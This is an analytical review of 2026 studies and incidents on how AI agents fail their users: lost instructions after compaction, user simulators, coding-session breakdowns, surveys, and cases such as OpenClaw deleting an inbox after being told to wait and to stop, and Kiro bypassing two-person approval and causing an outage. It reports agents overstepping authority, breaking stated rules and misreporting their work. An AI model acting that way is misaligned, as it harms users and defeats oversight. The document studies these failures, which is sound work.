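In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this after news reports that an agent had deleted someone's email. They asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, to look through an inbox and suggest deletions, and told it "don't act until I tell you to". Once the conversation passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it. A scripted user then wrote something like "continue", without approving any deletions.

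| Stage of the experiment | Sessions in which the agent deleted email |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the limit restated | 13 of 100 |

Part of the rise could come from the "continue" message and not from the summary, because the "before" sessions had not yet reached that message. But the lost limit clearly matters. The agent went on to delete email in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary left out the limit, compared with two of the 25 where the summary kept it.

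Restating the limit removed only about half of the problem. In the session the researchers show in detail, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional email and spam. An agent that reads "delete the spam" in its own notes and "don't act until I tell you to" from the user has conflicting instructions, and it sometimes follows the wrong one.

Wang and colleagues then inserted 15 such limits into long conversations and had various programs compact them. On average, only 17% of the limits survived. That figure is probably too low, partly because it includes two crude methods that kept essentially nothing. The ordinary chats were also long only because the researchers had joined about 128 separate ones, so a summariser could reasonably treat a rule from the first chat as no longer applying to the last. A fairer test used 126 limits that people had written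 in reports of software problems, within single unbroken jobs. Even there, no method kept more than 28.6%.

These experiments mostly used open-weight models. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger ones, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on jobs long enough to need several compactions. One job was to rebuild an existing program under three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and don't derive the new version from the old one. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth.

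For the two models that can read a million tokens at once, scores hardly changed however often the harness compacted the conversation. The agent could reread its code on disk and carry on, but the rules existed only in the conversation. A benchmark that checks only whether the program works would not detect that rules had been lost. In real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone roughly six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

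The evidence on stronger models is still limited. The rule-keeping results come from two programs, with two runs for each setup, and the models differed a lot. The figures also count rules missing from summaries rather than rules broken. If a summary leaves out a ban on using the internet, the agent may still never try to use it.

Agents can also become less likely to follow an instruction that is still in the conversation. *Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes this from the loss it studies, which it attributes to compaction. It cites work by Gamage in which agents followed "omission constraints", rules about what not to do, less and less as a conversation grew longer. Gamage attributes this to the model's attention being spread over more text. This problem is harder to fix than compaction, because no particular step removes the rule.

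Loss through compaction seems fixable. Wang and colleagues had a separate program collect the user's limits and attach them to every summary. More than 90% of the inserted limits then survived, and the agent complied with them at least 93% of the time in multiple-choice tests. Someone who can't change the harness could put a limit such as "never delete finance files" in the standing instructions, if the harness supplies them again after each compaction. A permission rule is safer still, because it doesn't depend on the record.

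### How closely simulated users resemble people

Nearly all the evidence about clarifying questions, late changes of mind and difficult users comes from experiments in which language models play the user. According to *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026), these simulated users are by default cooperative, consistent and similar to one another, and agents that do well with them often fail with people. The researchers used an automated search to produce simulated users with more varied personalities. In blind tests, annotators judged these users to be human 80.4% of the time, nearly twice as often as the default ones. Agents trained with the more varied users also did better in a study with live users than agents trained with the default ones.

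In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) studied what simulated users get wrong by replaying 351 real sessions in which people had worked with agents on projects such as web apps, games and designs. In one session, a user wanted a logo and a banner for a video channel. One agent delivered image files and another only text prompts for making them elsewhere, but the simulated user called both results "perfect". In another session, the real user complained that an on-screen marker wasn't updating, while the simulated user told the agent which function calls to fix, which was part of the agent's job.

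Errors like these can make an agent look better than it is, because the simulator accepts unfinished work or gives help that few real users could. They can also distort comparisons between agents. Zhou and colleagues had six simulators rank nine agents and compared each ranking with one based on real users' reactions. The best simulator reached a Kendall's tau of 0.67, where 1 means that two rankings agree completely and 0 means that they agree no more than chance. At 0.67, the two rankings put about 30 of the 36 possible pairs of agents in the same order. That is good enough to separate strong agents from weak ones, but not to choose between two similar ones.

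Researchers may not notice when a simulator misbehaves. Zhou and colleagues deliberately introduced ten faults, such as approving broken work or favouring one agent, and four earlier methods for checking simulators each caught at most six. Their method caught all ten, but they had designed both the faults and the method.

Basing the simulated user on a real person's session helps somewhat. In *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026), a program reads a recorded coding session and infers what the user wanted, what they would accept and what led them to make each request. A simulated user then pursues those aims with a new agent. For example, it objects to an early code commit only if the new agent makes one. In tests on 89 sessions, its replies scored 53.2 out of 100 for similarity to what the real user had written, and 44.9 when it had to write three in a row. These were the best scores of any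 simulator in the comparison, which suggests that imitating a particular person is hard.

The most common error was asking for extra work the real user never requested, which happened in 52% of the replays. Sixteen people also looked at replays of their own sessions. They said 49% of the simulated replies sounded like them, 38% sounded partly like them and 13% did not sound like them.

Kim and colleagues got better results when they used the method to compare agents. Their ranking of five models agreed with a ranking based on real users' sessions on nine of the ten pairs. This is encouraging, but five models is a small sample, and imperfect replies may matter less when every agent faces the same ones. Their simulated users also can't come up with new goals, even when the agent's work would have given the real person a new idea.

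These weaknesses affect some of the results on pressure more than others. The percentages for impatience and tangents depend directly on how the researchers wrote the customers, so they are a poor guide to how much a real person's bad mood would hurt an agent's performance. The deletions after compaction depend much less on a realistic user, because the user only contributed a word like "continue", which people do type. In AuthorizationBench, the agents never contacted the user in about two thirds of the runs, so most of the overstepping did not depend on how well a model can play a person. But the simulated user was written to refuse every forbidden action the agent proposed, whereas a busy person asked "Shall I remove the finance duplicates as well?" may just type yes.

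## Records of real sessions with coding agents

A recorded session contains what a person really typed, including any gaps in their instructions, whereas a simulated user can only imitate how a person would reply. The recordings in this section come from programming, where developers can save their conversations with an agent next to the code it produced. These developers were working on their own projects and had to deal with anything the agent broke.

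A log can still miss users' corrections and what they intended. Suppose someone asks an agent to clear out the old reports and then finds that the finance reports are gone. If they type "put the finance ones back", the log contains a correction. If they restore the files from a backup without telling the agent, or give up on the agent and sort the folder by hand, the log may look like a short session that went well. Even the typed correction doesn't show whether they had always wanted to keep those reports or decided to only when they noticed them missing. Users' own accounts are better evidence of what they were thinking.

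A log also can't show what would have happened if the agent had behaved differently. Kim and colleagues point out that each recorded message responds to what the recorded agent had just done, so sending the same messages to another agent may make no sense. If an agent deletes files without asking and the user objects, researchers can count the objection, but they can't tell from the log whether asking first would have prevented the objection.

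### How often users push back

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected sessions from developers who installed a logging tool made by the company Entire and agreed to publish the logs. The tool links each conversation to the developer's commits, which are saved versions of the code. The September 2026 version of the dataset has almost 18,000 sessions and 229,000 user messages, from 589 users and more than 700 projects.

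| What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Turns in which the user interrupted the agent | 4.5% |
| Turns in which the user pushed back on what the agent had done | 45.7% |
| Turns in which the agent stopped to ask for clarification | about 3% |
| Agent-written code that survived into commits | 59.4% |
| Sessions rated 50 or more out of 100 for success | 87.5% |

The first three rows cover only sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which make up about 69% of the dataset.

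Users objected to nearly half of what the agents did in sessions that mostly went well, partly because "pushback" covers more than agents' mistakes. A language model sorted the messages, and its guidelines counted three kinds as pushback: corrections, rejections ("undo that") and failure reports ("I get a 404 now"). Corrections include changes of direction, so "actually, let's do X instead" counts even if the agent had done exactly what the user asked. On 100 messages whose labels people had agreed on, the model was right 79% of the time about whether a message was pushback and 67% of the time about which kind. The true rate of pushback could therefore be several points higher or lower.

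The success ratings are also more generous than they seem. Another model assigned them, and its guidelines give scores of 50 to 69 to sessions that made real progress but left a significant part unfinished or a known defect in place. So 87.5% is the share of sessions that made at least that much progress. The dataset also leaves out sessions where the user threw away all of the agent's work, because the tool publishes a session only when there is a commit to attach it to. The average rating was 73.2. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if abandoned sessions made up 20% of the true total and scored zero, the average would be 58.6.

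Before committing, users deleted about 30% of the code that agents wrote. Some of that code surely came from misunderstandings, but developers also try an approach, learn something and drop it. In sessions where the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code, which the researchers call "vibe coding", 65.0% of the agent's code survived. That could mean the code was better or users checked it less. Across all sessions, the share of agent code that survived rose from 44.3% in the April version of the dataset to 59.4% in September, but the dataset had more than tripled and taken in a wider mix of agents, so the rise may not be due to better agents.

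Users often interrupted at a sensible moment. Some coding agents have a planning mode, in which they work out what to do before changing anything. The step that ends this mode made up only 0.1% of all tool calls, but it was the last call in 14.7% of the turns that users interrupted. These users had apparently seen the plan and stopped the agent before it changed any code.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that new users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, interrupted it in 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users also let it run without approving its actions in more than 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users. Anthropic suggests that as people gain experience, they move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also give the agent harder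 tasks, which would lead to more interruptions.

The two sources differ on how often the agent asks questions. Anthropic found that on complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks. In SWE-chat, the agent asked less often than users interrupted it, and the paper notes that this rate is much lower than Anthropic's. The counting methods may explain part of the difference. SWE-chat seems to count only uses of a dedicated question tool, whereas Anthropic had Claude read each session and judge why the agent had stopped. A question at the end of an ordinary message could therefore count in Anthropic's study but not in SWE-chat.

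Many of these questions also had little to do with unclear instructions. According to Anthropic, 13% of Claude's stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. In 35%, it offered a choice between approaches, and in 12% it needed a password or other access.

### How often the goal changes

To describe how people direct agents, Baumann and colleagues had a model assign each session to one of four user types:

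- An **expert nitpicker** keeps the same goal throughout and makes precise corrections to how the agent pursues it.
- A **vague requester** asks for something in broad terms, leaves most decisions to the agent and seldom corrects details.
- A **mind changer** shifts the goal or reverses earlier instructions during the session.
- **Other** covers sessions that are too short to judge or that fit none of these descriptions.

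In one session, the user first wanted to hide a command in a program and then decided to remove it entirely. This counts as a change of mind because the user wanted a different result. A user who points out that the agent has overlooked an existing data field is only correcting how the agent gets to the same result.

Mind changers accounted for 4.6% of vibe coding sessions and 8.0% of the others, or between 6% and 7% overall. Expert nitpickers were the most common type, even in vibe coding, where they made up 36.7% of sessions. The types describe sessions rather than users, who often had sessions of different types.

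These figures are rough. The model chose only the dominant pattern in each session, so someone who made twenty precise corrections and changed their mind once would probably count as a nitpicker. The share of sessions with at least one change of goal must therefore be higher. However, the model matched the human label only 69% of the time, so it may also have overcounted this rare type. If it had mistaken 3% of the remaining sessions for mind changing, those errors would make up about two fifths of the mind changers it found.

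Anthropic found a similar pattern. Of the interruptions it studied, 5% were to change the requirements, while 32% were to supply missing technical context or a correction. This count would miss any users who changed their minds but waited until the agent finished to say so.

Adding to a goal is far more common than redirecting it. Tang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Programming by Chat*, studied 11,579 sessions and 74,998 messages from 899 developers who used AI assistants inside a code editor. The developers had saved their chat histories in public projects. A model labelled each message with one or more purposes:

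| Purpose of the message | Share of all messages |
|---|---|
| Ask for something new | 5.9% |
| Adjust or refine existing work | 24.8% |
| Correct work that ran but missed what the user meant | 7.2% |
| Set rules for how the assistant should behave | 6.1% |

Corrections of missed intent made up 0.7% of opening messages and 8.4% of later ones. This is mostly because there is nothing to correct until the assistant has done something, but it also fits a general pattern in which developers asked for part of what they wanted, looked at the result and then asked for more. A third of the messages were no longer than 50 characters. A message as short as "Nope, still gray" is clear to an assistant that has just tried to change a colour, but not to anyone without that context.

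Tang and colleagues attribute these refinements either to the assistant straying from what the developer wanted or to a change in the requirements, as when a developer added a field to one part of a system and needed the rest to match. The labels don't separate the two, so the 24.8% doesn't measure the rate of either misunderstandings or changes of mind. The logs also don't consistently record clicks that accept or reject a piece of code, so some of the quickest corrections are missing.

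Users usually add to, clarify or revise the requirements of larger jobs after the first message. In *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) turned recorded sessions into programming tasks, using company records and public logs of the kind in SWE-chat. In 87.6% of the tasks, the final requirements depended on something the user had added, clarified or revised later. About 14% of the tasks ran over more than one session. The researchers kept only jobs that changed between 100 and 5,000 lines of code, which excluded the small requests that one message is most likely to cover.

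Late messages are therefore normal in this kind of work, but most seem to add details or corrections without changing the goal. Reversals, which InterruptBench tests alongside additions, look much less common. An agent that treats the first message as the whole request will often be wrong, but more often about the details than about the user's goal.

### Clear instructions that agents broke

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the same research group, examined 20,574 sessions for "breakdowns", cases where the agent departed from what the user had asked for or meant and the user visibly objected or corrected it. Of these sessions, 5,785 came from an early version of SWE-chat, so where the two studies agree, they are only partly independent evidence.

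The researchers used GPT-5.4 at each stage:

1. The model read each whole session and listed possible breakdowns, with quotations as evidence. This produced 29,896 candidates.
2. It checked each candidate against its quotations and kept 16,118, or 53.9%. Many of the rejected ones accused the agent of not doing something when the log might simply not have recorded it. In others, the model disapproved of the agent's behaviour but the user had not complained.
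3. It labelled each remaining breakdown with its form, cause, cost and resolution. A breakdown could have more than one form.

Two people then reviewed 200 of the breakdowns and judged 93% to be real. The labels are less reliable, matching the agreed human labels 84% of the time for the form of the breakdown, 72% for the cause and 64% for the severity of the damage. The two people initially agreed on the cause only 65% of the time, so some of these cases are hard for anyone to classify.

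| Form of breakdown | Share of breakdowns | Commonest cause reported |
|---|---|---|
| Broke a limit or rule the user had stated | 38.33% | Didn't follow a clear instruction (73.68%) |
| Misread what the user wanted | 26.95% | The request was underspecified (44.10%) |
| Misreported its own work | 22.58% | Unclear from the log (48.17%) |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% | Unclear from the log (49.50%) |
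| Misdiagnosed the technical problem | 11.56% | Acted before checking enough (41.01%) |
| Did more than the user asked | 10.20% | Expanded the task (66.99%) |

(The remaining forms, such as malformed commands, were rare.)

Some of the misreadings came from ambiguous wording. One developer asked "could we paginate?" and the agent built a page that loads more items as the user scrolls. The developer then had to ask how to get to the next page. In another session, a developer asked why a slide was in landscape format. The agent took this as a complaint and changed the format, although the developer wanted the whole presentation in landscape.

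When agents broke rules, they asked for confirmation after users had told them not to, or marked tasks as done without the approval the user required. One developer asked for a minimal change to let a database column hold empty values, and the agent turned it into a full migration.

Multiplying the shares in the table gives about 28% of all breakdowns as broken rules that the researchers attributed to ignoring a clear instruction, and about 12% as misreadings caused by an underspecified request. More careful wording might have prevented many of the misreadings, but few of the broken rules.

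This comparison has several limitations. Users are more likely to complain in writing when an agent breaks a rule they have just typed than when it makes a small error they can fix themselves, so the logs overrepresent broken rules. Omissions the user never notices are also absent from the logs. If the finance reports disappear and nobody looks for them until March, the session contains no breakdown. "Didn't follow a clear instruction" is also partly a leftover category, which the model was told to use when no more specific cause explained the failure.

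Even the distinction between stated and unstated limits is sometimes blurred. In one of the study's main examples of a broken explicit rule, an agent helping a developer set up passwordless login changed the cloud settings in a way that destroyed existing user accounts, then prepared changes that would have deleted them again. But the researchers write that the limit "should have been inferred" once the loss was visible. The developer had objected only by the time of the second attempt, so the first deletion looks more like a failure to guess an obvious limit.

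Still, the basic finding is plausible, since many users did state their limits. In the group's earlier study, their messages included rules such as "only analyze; do not modify the code" and "if you encounter an error, stop and ask me". Agents can also fail when they are given all the requirements. When Lu and colleagues put all of each job's requirements into one statement, the best of 12 combinations of model and harness solved 39.3% of the public tasks on a single try. Some of those failures may come from tests that rejected good solutions, but missing requirements can't explain most of them.

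Broken rules made up a larger share of breakdowns where the agent worked more independently. The share was 49.49% in command-line sessions, where users tend to hand over larger jobs, and 32.26% in code editors. Underspecified requests caused 11.15% of breakdowns on the command line and 17.65% in editors. The two settings also differ in the agents people used and the tasks they chose, so greater independence may not explain these differences. From February 2025 to April 2026, breakdowns per user message fell, but broken rules made up a growing share of them.

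Breakdowns were also much rarer than pushback. In command-line sessions, Tang and colleagues found about five breakdowns for every 100 user messages, whereas Baumann's team classed about 46 of every 100 messages as pushback. The breakdown study counted only problems that had materially held up the user's work, and it could treat several complaints about the same fault as one breakdown. A developer who typed "still not working" three times could therefore count as three pushback messages but only one breakdown.

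### What the breakdowns cost

In 90.50% of breakdowns, the user lost only effort and trust, because the agent had wasted their time or misreported its progress without damaging the project. Another 8.44% involved damage that was easy to reverse, and only 11 cases, or 0.07%, involved damage that was hard to undo. Most of those 11 happened when an agent went beyond what the user had authorised. One agent finalised a software release without confirmation, and another rewrote a project's saved history and deleted the developer's uncommitted work.

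Severity was the least accurate label, so the exact count of 11 is unreliable. When the researchers repeated the analysis on 500 sessions with Claude Opus 4.8, serious damage again made up less than 2% of breakdowns. This supports the view that serious damage is rare, but it could still be many times more common than 0.07%. Some of the worst cases may also be missing from the logs, because a developer whose project an agent has wrecked may never publish the session.

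Users seem to have prompted most of the repairs. Only 9.33% of breakdowns had a visible resolution. In 91.49% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the user pointed it out, and in 2.99% it corrected itself. However, the study identified breakdowns by looking for users' objections, so it would usually have missed cases where an agent fixed its own mistake before the user said anything. The figures therefore don't measure how often agents catch their own errors.

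The low rate of lasting damage also depends on someone watching the agent. A developer who reads each change can object before the agent builds on it, which isn't possible for someone who leaves it running overnight. When breakdowns caused damage, it reached systems outside the project, such as live websites, in 7.82% of command-line cases and 1.60% of editor cases.

### Why other kinds of work may differ

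Software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls that Anthropic sampled from customers who build their own agents on its models, and no other field came close. Agents' coding work is also unusually easy to supervise, because a developer can run the code, test it and compare it with the previous version before releasing it. Anthropic notes that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take far more effort. In those fields, a low rate of pushback might only mean that users hadn't noticed the mistakes.

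Developers can also usually reverse a bad edit in seconds, because their tools keep old versions of the code. Emails and purchases are harder to undo. Anthropic's estimate that only 0.8% of tool calls were irreversible is less reassuring for these tasks, partly because so many of the calls came from programming. The estimate also counts single calls rather than whole jobs. If irreversible calls were spread evenly, a job with 50 calls would include 0.4 of them on average. In practice, they probably cluster in jobs that require sending messages, such as answering customers.

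The people in these logs are unusual too. SWE-chat's users chose to install a new tool and publish their conversations, and about 16% of the sessions come from the toolmaker's own project. In *Programming by Chat*, 67.3% of the projects had a single contributor. A later study by Anthropic covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, so the public datasets cover only a small part of even one product's use. Developers are also used to spelling out what a machine should do. Office workers without that practice may leave more out of their requests and find it harder to recognise what the agent got wrong.

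Goals may also shift more often in tasks other than coding. A developer fixing a bug usually knows what a working program should do, even if the details come later. Someone shopping for a sofa may start with a budget and a colour, then give up both after seeing what is available. Users changed their minds in between 6% and 7% of coding sessions, but that figure is a poor guide to how often a shopper would redirect the agent.

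## What users report about delegating to agents

A session log may show that a user objected to something, but only the user can say what they had expected. Users' accounts are most useful when the instruction never mentioned what went wrong. They are less useful for estimating how often agents fail, because people can report only the failures they noticed and remember.

### Complaints on Reddit

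Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities that discuss AI agents and coding tools. They looked for "delegation failures", in which an agent carried out a task in a way that went against the user's expectations, even if the task succeeded. This included an agent that fixed a bug but also rewrote three unrelated files, but not an agent that wasn't capable of fixing the bug.

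The researchers sorted an initial 120 failure reports by hand and had a language model search for kinds they had missed, which brought the total to 23. A model then labelled the whole collection and found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. These are the most common kinds, along with two that concern asking the user:

| What the agent did | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|
| Kept running without making progress | 15.4% |
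| Broke an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| Departed from the agreed or expected procedure | 11.5% |
| Misreported what it had done | 10.3% |
| Used far more time or money than the task needed | 9.1% |
| Went beyond the scope of the task | 7.5% |
| Stopped before the task was finished | 4.5% |
| Took a consequential step without asking | 4.2% |
| Asked when it should have gone ahead | 1.2% |

These figures don't measure how often the failures happen, because nobody knows how many tasks the people behind the posts had delegated. The 7.5% is a share of complaints, and it could come from agents that overstep once in ten tasks or once in ten thousand. The communities also focus heavily on programming, and the model missed about a third of the failures in a sample that people had checked.

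People also choose what to post about. Complaints about missing confirmations outnumber complaints about needless questions by more than three to one, but a needless question is usually too minor to post about. In a later survey, people rated needless questions 1.93 out of 5 for seriousness, one of the lowest scores. Developers therefore can't use the ratio to judge whether an agent asks too little or too much.

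Trends in the shares are hard to interpret for the same reason. Between January 2025 and June 2026, failures to follow instructions, plans or procedures fell from 31% to 21% of reported failures, while broken rules made up a growing share of breakdowns in session logs. Both could be true, because complaints on Reddit about agents that ran on or wasted resources grew over the same period, which would have lowered the other shares.

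### What people remember

Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 people who used agents often. Before showing them any examples, the researchers asked each person to describe a time when an agent had gone wrong. Only 36 described a specific delegation failure, and all the answers together covered 14 of the 23 kinds of failure. Each person then read short scenarios illustrating five of these kinds and said whether they had experienced each one. With these prompts, each of the 23 kinds was reported by at least one person. Of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery or apology, 13 had experienced it, although nobody had mentioned it unprompted.

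The share of survey respondents who had experienced a given kind of failure was almost unrelated to how often that failure came up on Reddit (a correlation of 0.03). But the survey's figures are rough because only 14 to 17 people rated each kind. One different answer would change a share by six or seven percentage points, and this noise weakens any correlation. The shares also count everyone who had ever experienced a failure, so they are a poor measure of how often it happens to them.

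The researchers also found that the failures people had seen more often tended to have less developed research. Eleven of 17 people had seen an agent run on without progress, a failure that still has no agreed name. Only one of 14 had seen an agent expose private information, which has its own benchmarks and workshop. That attention may well be justified, since an agent that leaks private information can do much more harm than one that runs on without progress.

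Self-reports can show that a kind of failure happens, and they are the best evidence of what users expected and what bothered them. They are weaker evidence of causes, because a post about an agent that ignored an instruction may not include the full session record. Memory can also change after a loss, so a user who had never thought about the finance reports may sincerely remember always wanting to keep them.

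### The mistakes users miss

Participants also rated how serious each failure was and how easy it was to notice. Across the 23 kinds of failure, the more serious ones tended to be harder to notice, with a correlation of −0.61. Failures that were both serious and hard to notice included bypassing a security control, taking a consequential step without asking, and reporting work the agent hadn't done.

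These ratings are opinions, and people may consider a failure serious partly because it is hard to notice. Many people also rated failures they had never experienced. For example, only five of the 17 people who rated security bypasses had experienced one. People who had only imagined a failure rated it about 0.6 points more serious and 0.5 points harder to notice than people who had experienced it, which would strengthen the correlation for rare failures. But average seriousness ranged from 1.83 to 4.24, so this difference is unlikely to explain the whole correlation. Even people who had experienced a failure could describe only the times they had noticed it.

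If the pattern is real, the mistakes a user catches are a poor guide to the ones that remain. Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes, ten of them serious, and the user catches 80% of the minor ones but only 40% of the serious ones. The user has caught 76 mistakes and may feel in control. But six of the remaining 24 are serious, so the share of serious mistakes has risen from one in ten to one in four.

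Experiments in which people check an agent's work support the concern. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced faulty code. People readily found the fault when it made a test fail, but often missed it and remained confident when the code passed the available checks. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the fault and misread it. In earlier interviews with 12 other people, some said they had realised they weren't checking properly only after something visibly went wrong, so a survey would miss lapses that people hadn't noticed.

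Better displays may not be enough to help users catch an agent's mistakes. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied a web-browsing agent in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. In one session, the agent wrote in its log that it had added three items to a food order. The participant believed it, but the basket held only two. The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with 12 people, the display helped them find errors faster but made no meaningful difference to their accuracy, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. With so few participants, the test could have missed a modest improvement in accuracy.

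Relying on users to catch errors works best for obvious errors. In the shared folder, a user would notice an error message or an empty archive, but would be much less likely to question the message "Archived 38 old reports and told the team", even if three of the 38 were current.

### Writing more for an AI than for a colleague

People who have had trouble with an agent often respond by writing more instructions. Among survey participants who had experienced a failure, changing the instructions made up 36% of the longer-term remedies they described, more than any other type. One developer whose agent had changed too much discarded its work, made the fix by hand and began spelling out the limits of each task. The developer also stopped trusting the agent's summaries and now reads every change.

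Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, studied how this affects the way people describe a long task. They asked 16 engineers, researchers and designers, all experienced with AI, to choose a project that would take months. Each person spent 20 minutes describing it for a human colleague and 20 minutes for an AI. The descriptions for the AI averaged 346 words, against 175 for the human. People gave the colleague a general direction (the "compass" of the title), while they gave the AI detailed steps, sources and check-ins (the "railway tracks").

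One participant planning a home renovation told the AI to check the city's building and planning departments, neighbourhood records and social media posts for the local building rules. He said he would give a human only the first two paragraphs of his instructions, which explained the project, because he expected anyone he hired to know about the planning department already.

Nobody ran the instructions, so we can't tell from the study whether the longer ones would have worked better. They may help with limits the user already knows about, since agents in *AM-Bench* almost always kept to limits when the full instruction stated them. But longer instructions also give the user more work. A colleague has training, knows how the organisation works and can ask about the rest along the way, whereas the user has to predict what an AI won't know and write it down before the work starts.

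The word counts may exaggerate the burden, though. Participants had the same 20 minutes for each version, so the longer one didn't take them more time. Some also gave the AI large amounts of unsorted material because they didn't have to protect its attention. They would have condensed that material for a person, and writing 175 well-chosen words can be harder than pasting in 346.

Longer instructions also can't include what the user hasn't thought of, such as the auditors' visit. One participant said that people often don't have a clear picture of what they want at the start, and a stricter specification might commit the agent to the wrong picture. Longer instructions make most sense for recurring jobs, where the user can add missing details as they notice them and spread the effort over many runs.

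Petridis and colleagues suggest a "test run", in which the agent first does a small version of the whole job. In the shared folder, it could archive five reports, draft the email and wait. The user would then only have to recognise a problem, which should be easier than predicting one. The survey participants had similarly recognised failures that they couldn't recall unprompted. The researchers haven't tested the idea, and the five reports might not include one the auditors need.

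### Unhappy with a good result

An agent can produce what the user wanted and still leave them wishing it had stopped to ask. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, call this "delegation regret". They had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw for five everyday tasks and rate each one from 1 to 5:

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
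| Find a payment deadline in some files | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for an assignment | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students said that the agent sending the email without confirmation was a risk or a source of confusion, although most thought the email itself was adequate or good. The choice of assignment file mattered more, but the agent only gave its answer and left the student to submit the file.

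Pochampally and colleagues conclude that the agent went beyond what the students would have authorised. That is debatable, because the task was to write the email and send it. One student acknowledged telling the agent to send it, but still thought it should have waited for a person to review the text. The students seem to have understood "send it" as "show it to me, then send it", and OpenClaw followed the instruction literally. The request was again missing information, in this case a step so familiar that people didn't think to ask for it.

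The email was also the task with the lowest success rating, so doubts about quality may explain some of the lost trust. Such doubts are less likely to explain the reaction to the schedule task, where eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file without telling them, even though they generally rated the schedule highly. The study has other limits. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, and the students used a test account, so a real email to a professor might have bothered them more.

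The findings are still a reason not to use satisfaction with the result as a measure of whether an agent stayed within its authority. AuthorizationBench scores the two separately for this reason. The findings also suggest that users want different levels of supervision for different tasks. The same students who wanted to approve an email were fairly content to let the agent search files and make recommendations without asking.

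### Permission that outlasts its purpose

The students judged one task at a time, but an agent may keep its access long after the task ends. Suppose a user connects an agent to the finance folder in December so it can find duplicate reports. In June, they ask it to send a client "our latest figures", and it attaches an internal forecast from that folder. The user granted the access for a different job and may have forgotten about it.

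Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, call this "overextension of delegated authority". It is one of 12 kinds of failure in their taxonomy, which they built from 695 incidents in two public databases. They found it in 44 incidents, 28 of which involved highly autonomous agents. In 261 incidents, systems went beyond what the user had understood the current task to allow. These counts depend on what journalists and others chose to record, so, like the Reddit shares, they don't measure how often such failures happen. Gradual overextension may be especially easy to miss, because no single exchange needs to look wrong.

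In one reported case, Microsoft Copilot kept returning stored material from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners had made them private. In another, an engineer at Amazon assigned a bug to the company's coding agent, Kiro, which inherited the engineer's elevated access. Two people normally had to approve changes to live systems, but this access let Kiro bypass that rule. Kiro deleted and recreated the environment it was working on, and a cloud service in mainland China went down for about 13 hours.

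Copilot's access lasted too long, while Kiro's passed immediately from a person to the agent. An expiry date would help with the first problem but not the second, which calls for giving the agent its own, narrower permissions. In the office, the agent's access to the finance folder could end once it finishes looking for duplicates. It would then have to ask again in June, giving the user a chance to notice which figures it was about to send.

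## Case reports of agents that acted against their users' wishes

Incident databases record only a few labels for each case, but five incidents from 2026 are described in enough detail to compare what the user asked for with what the agent did. The main witness in each case is the user who gave the instruction, and most of the news coverage repeats that person's account.

### The inbox

In February, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, connected the AI agent OpenClaw to her email. (Alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend.) She asked it to "check this inbox too and suggest what you would archive or delete", and added "don't action until I tell you to". The same instruction had worked well on a small "toy inbox", but on her real one the agent started deleting emails. Simon Willison, a programmer, reproduced her account on his blog.

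A screenshot shows Yue trying to stop the agent. She asked it what it was doing at 6:00 pm, then typed "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands, including one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". According to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, the agent deleted hundreds of emails, and Yue had to intervene physically because she couldn't stop it remotely.

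According to Yue, the large inbox triggered compaction, and the summary lost her instruction to wait. Wang and colleagues' compaction experiment makes this plausible, but an analysis on the website CoClaw notes that nothing in the public record independently confirms it. Yue wasn't certain either. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her reply to someone who suspected that standing instructions to "be proactive" were to blame. She said she had deleted all the ones she could find beforehand but might have missed something.

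Compaction could explain why the agent started deleting, because the order to wait may no longer have been in its prompt. But it can't explain why the agent carried on after being told "Stop don't do anything", which makes sense without any earlier instruction. Either the harness held the new messages back until the agent had finished its current work, or the model read them and continued anyway.

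In this case, the agent broke a stated limit and then didn't act on a late message. The OECD entry records that the agent ignored a safety rule, but according to Yue, it had lost the rule. The difference matters because an agent that has lost a rule may obey it if somebody repeats it.

### The production database

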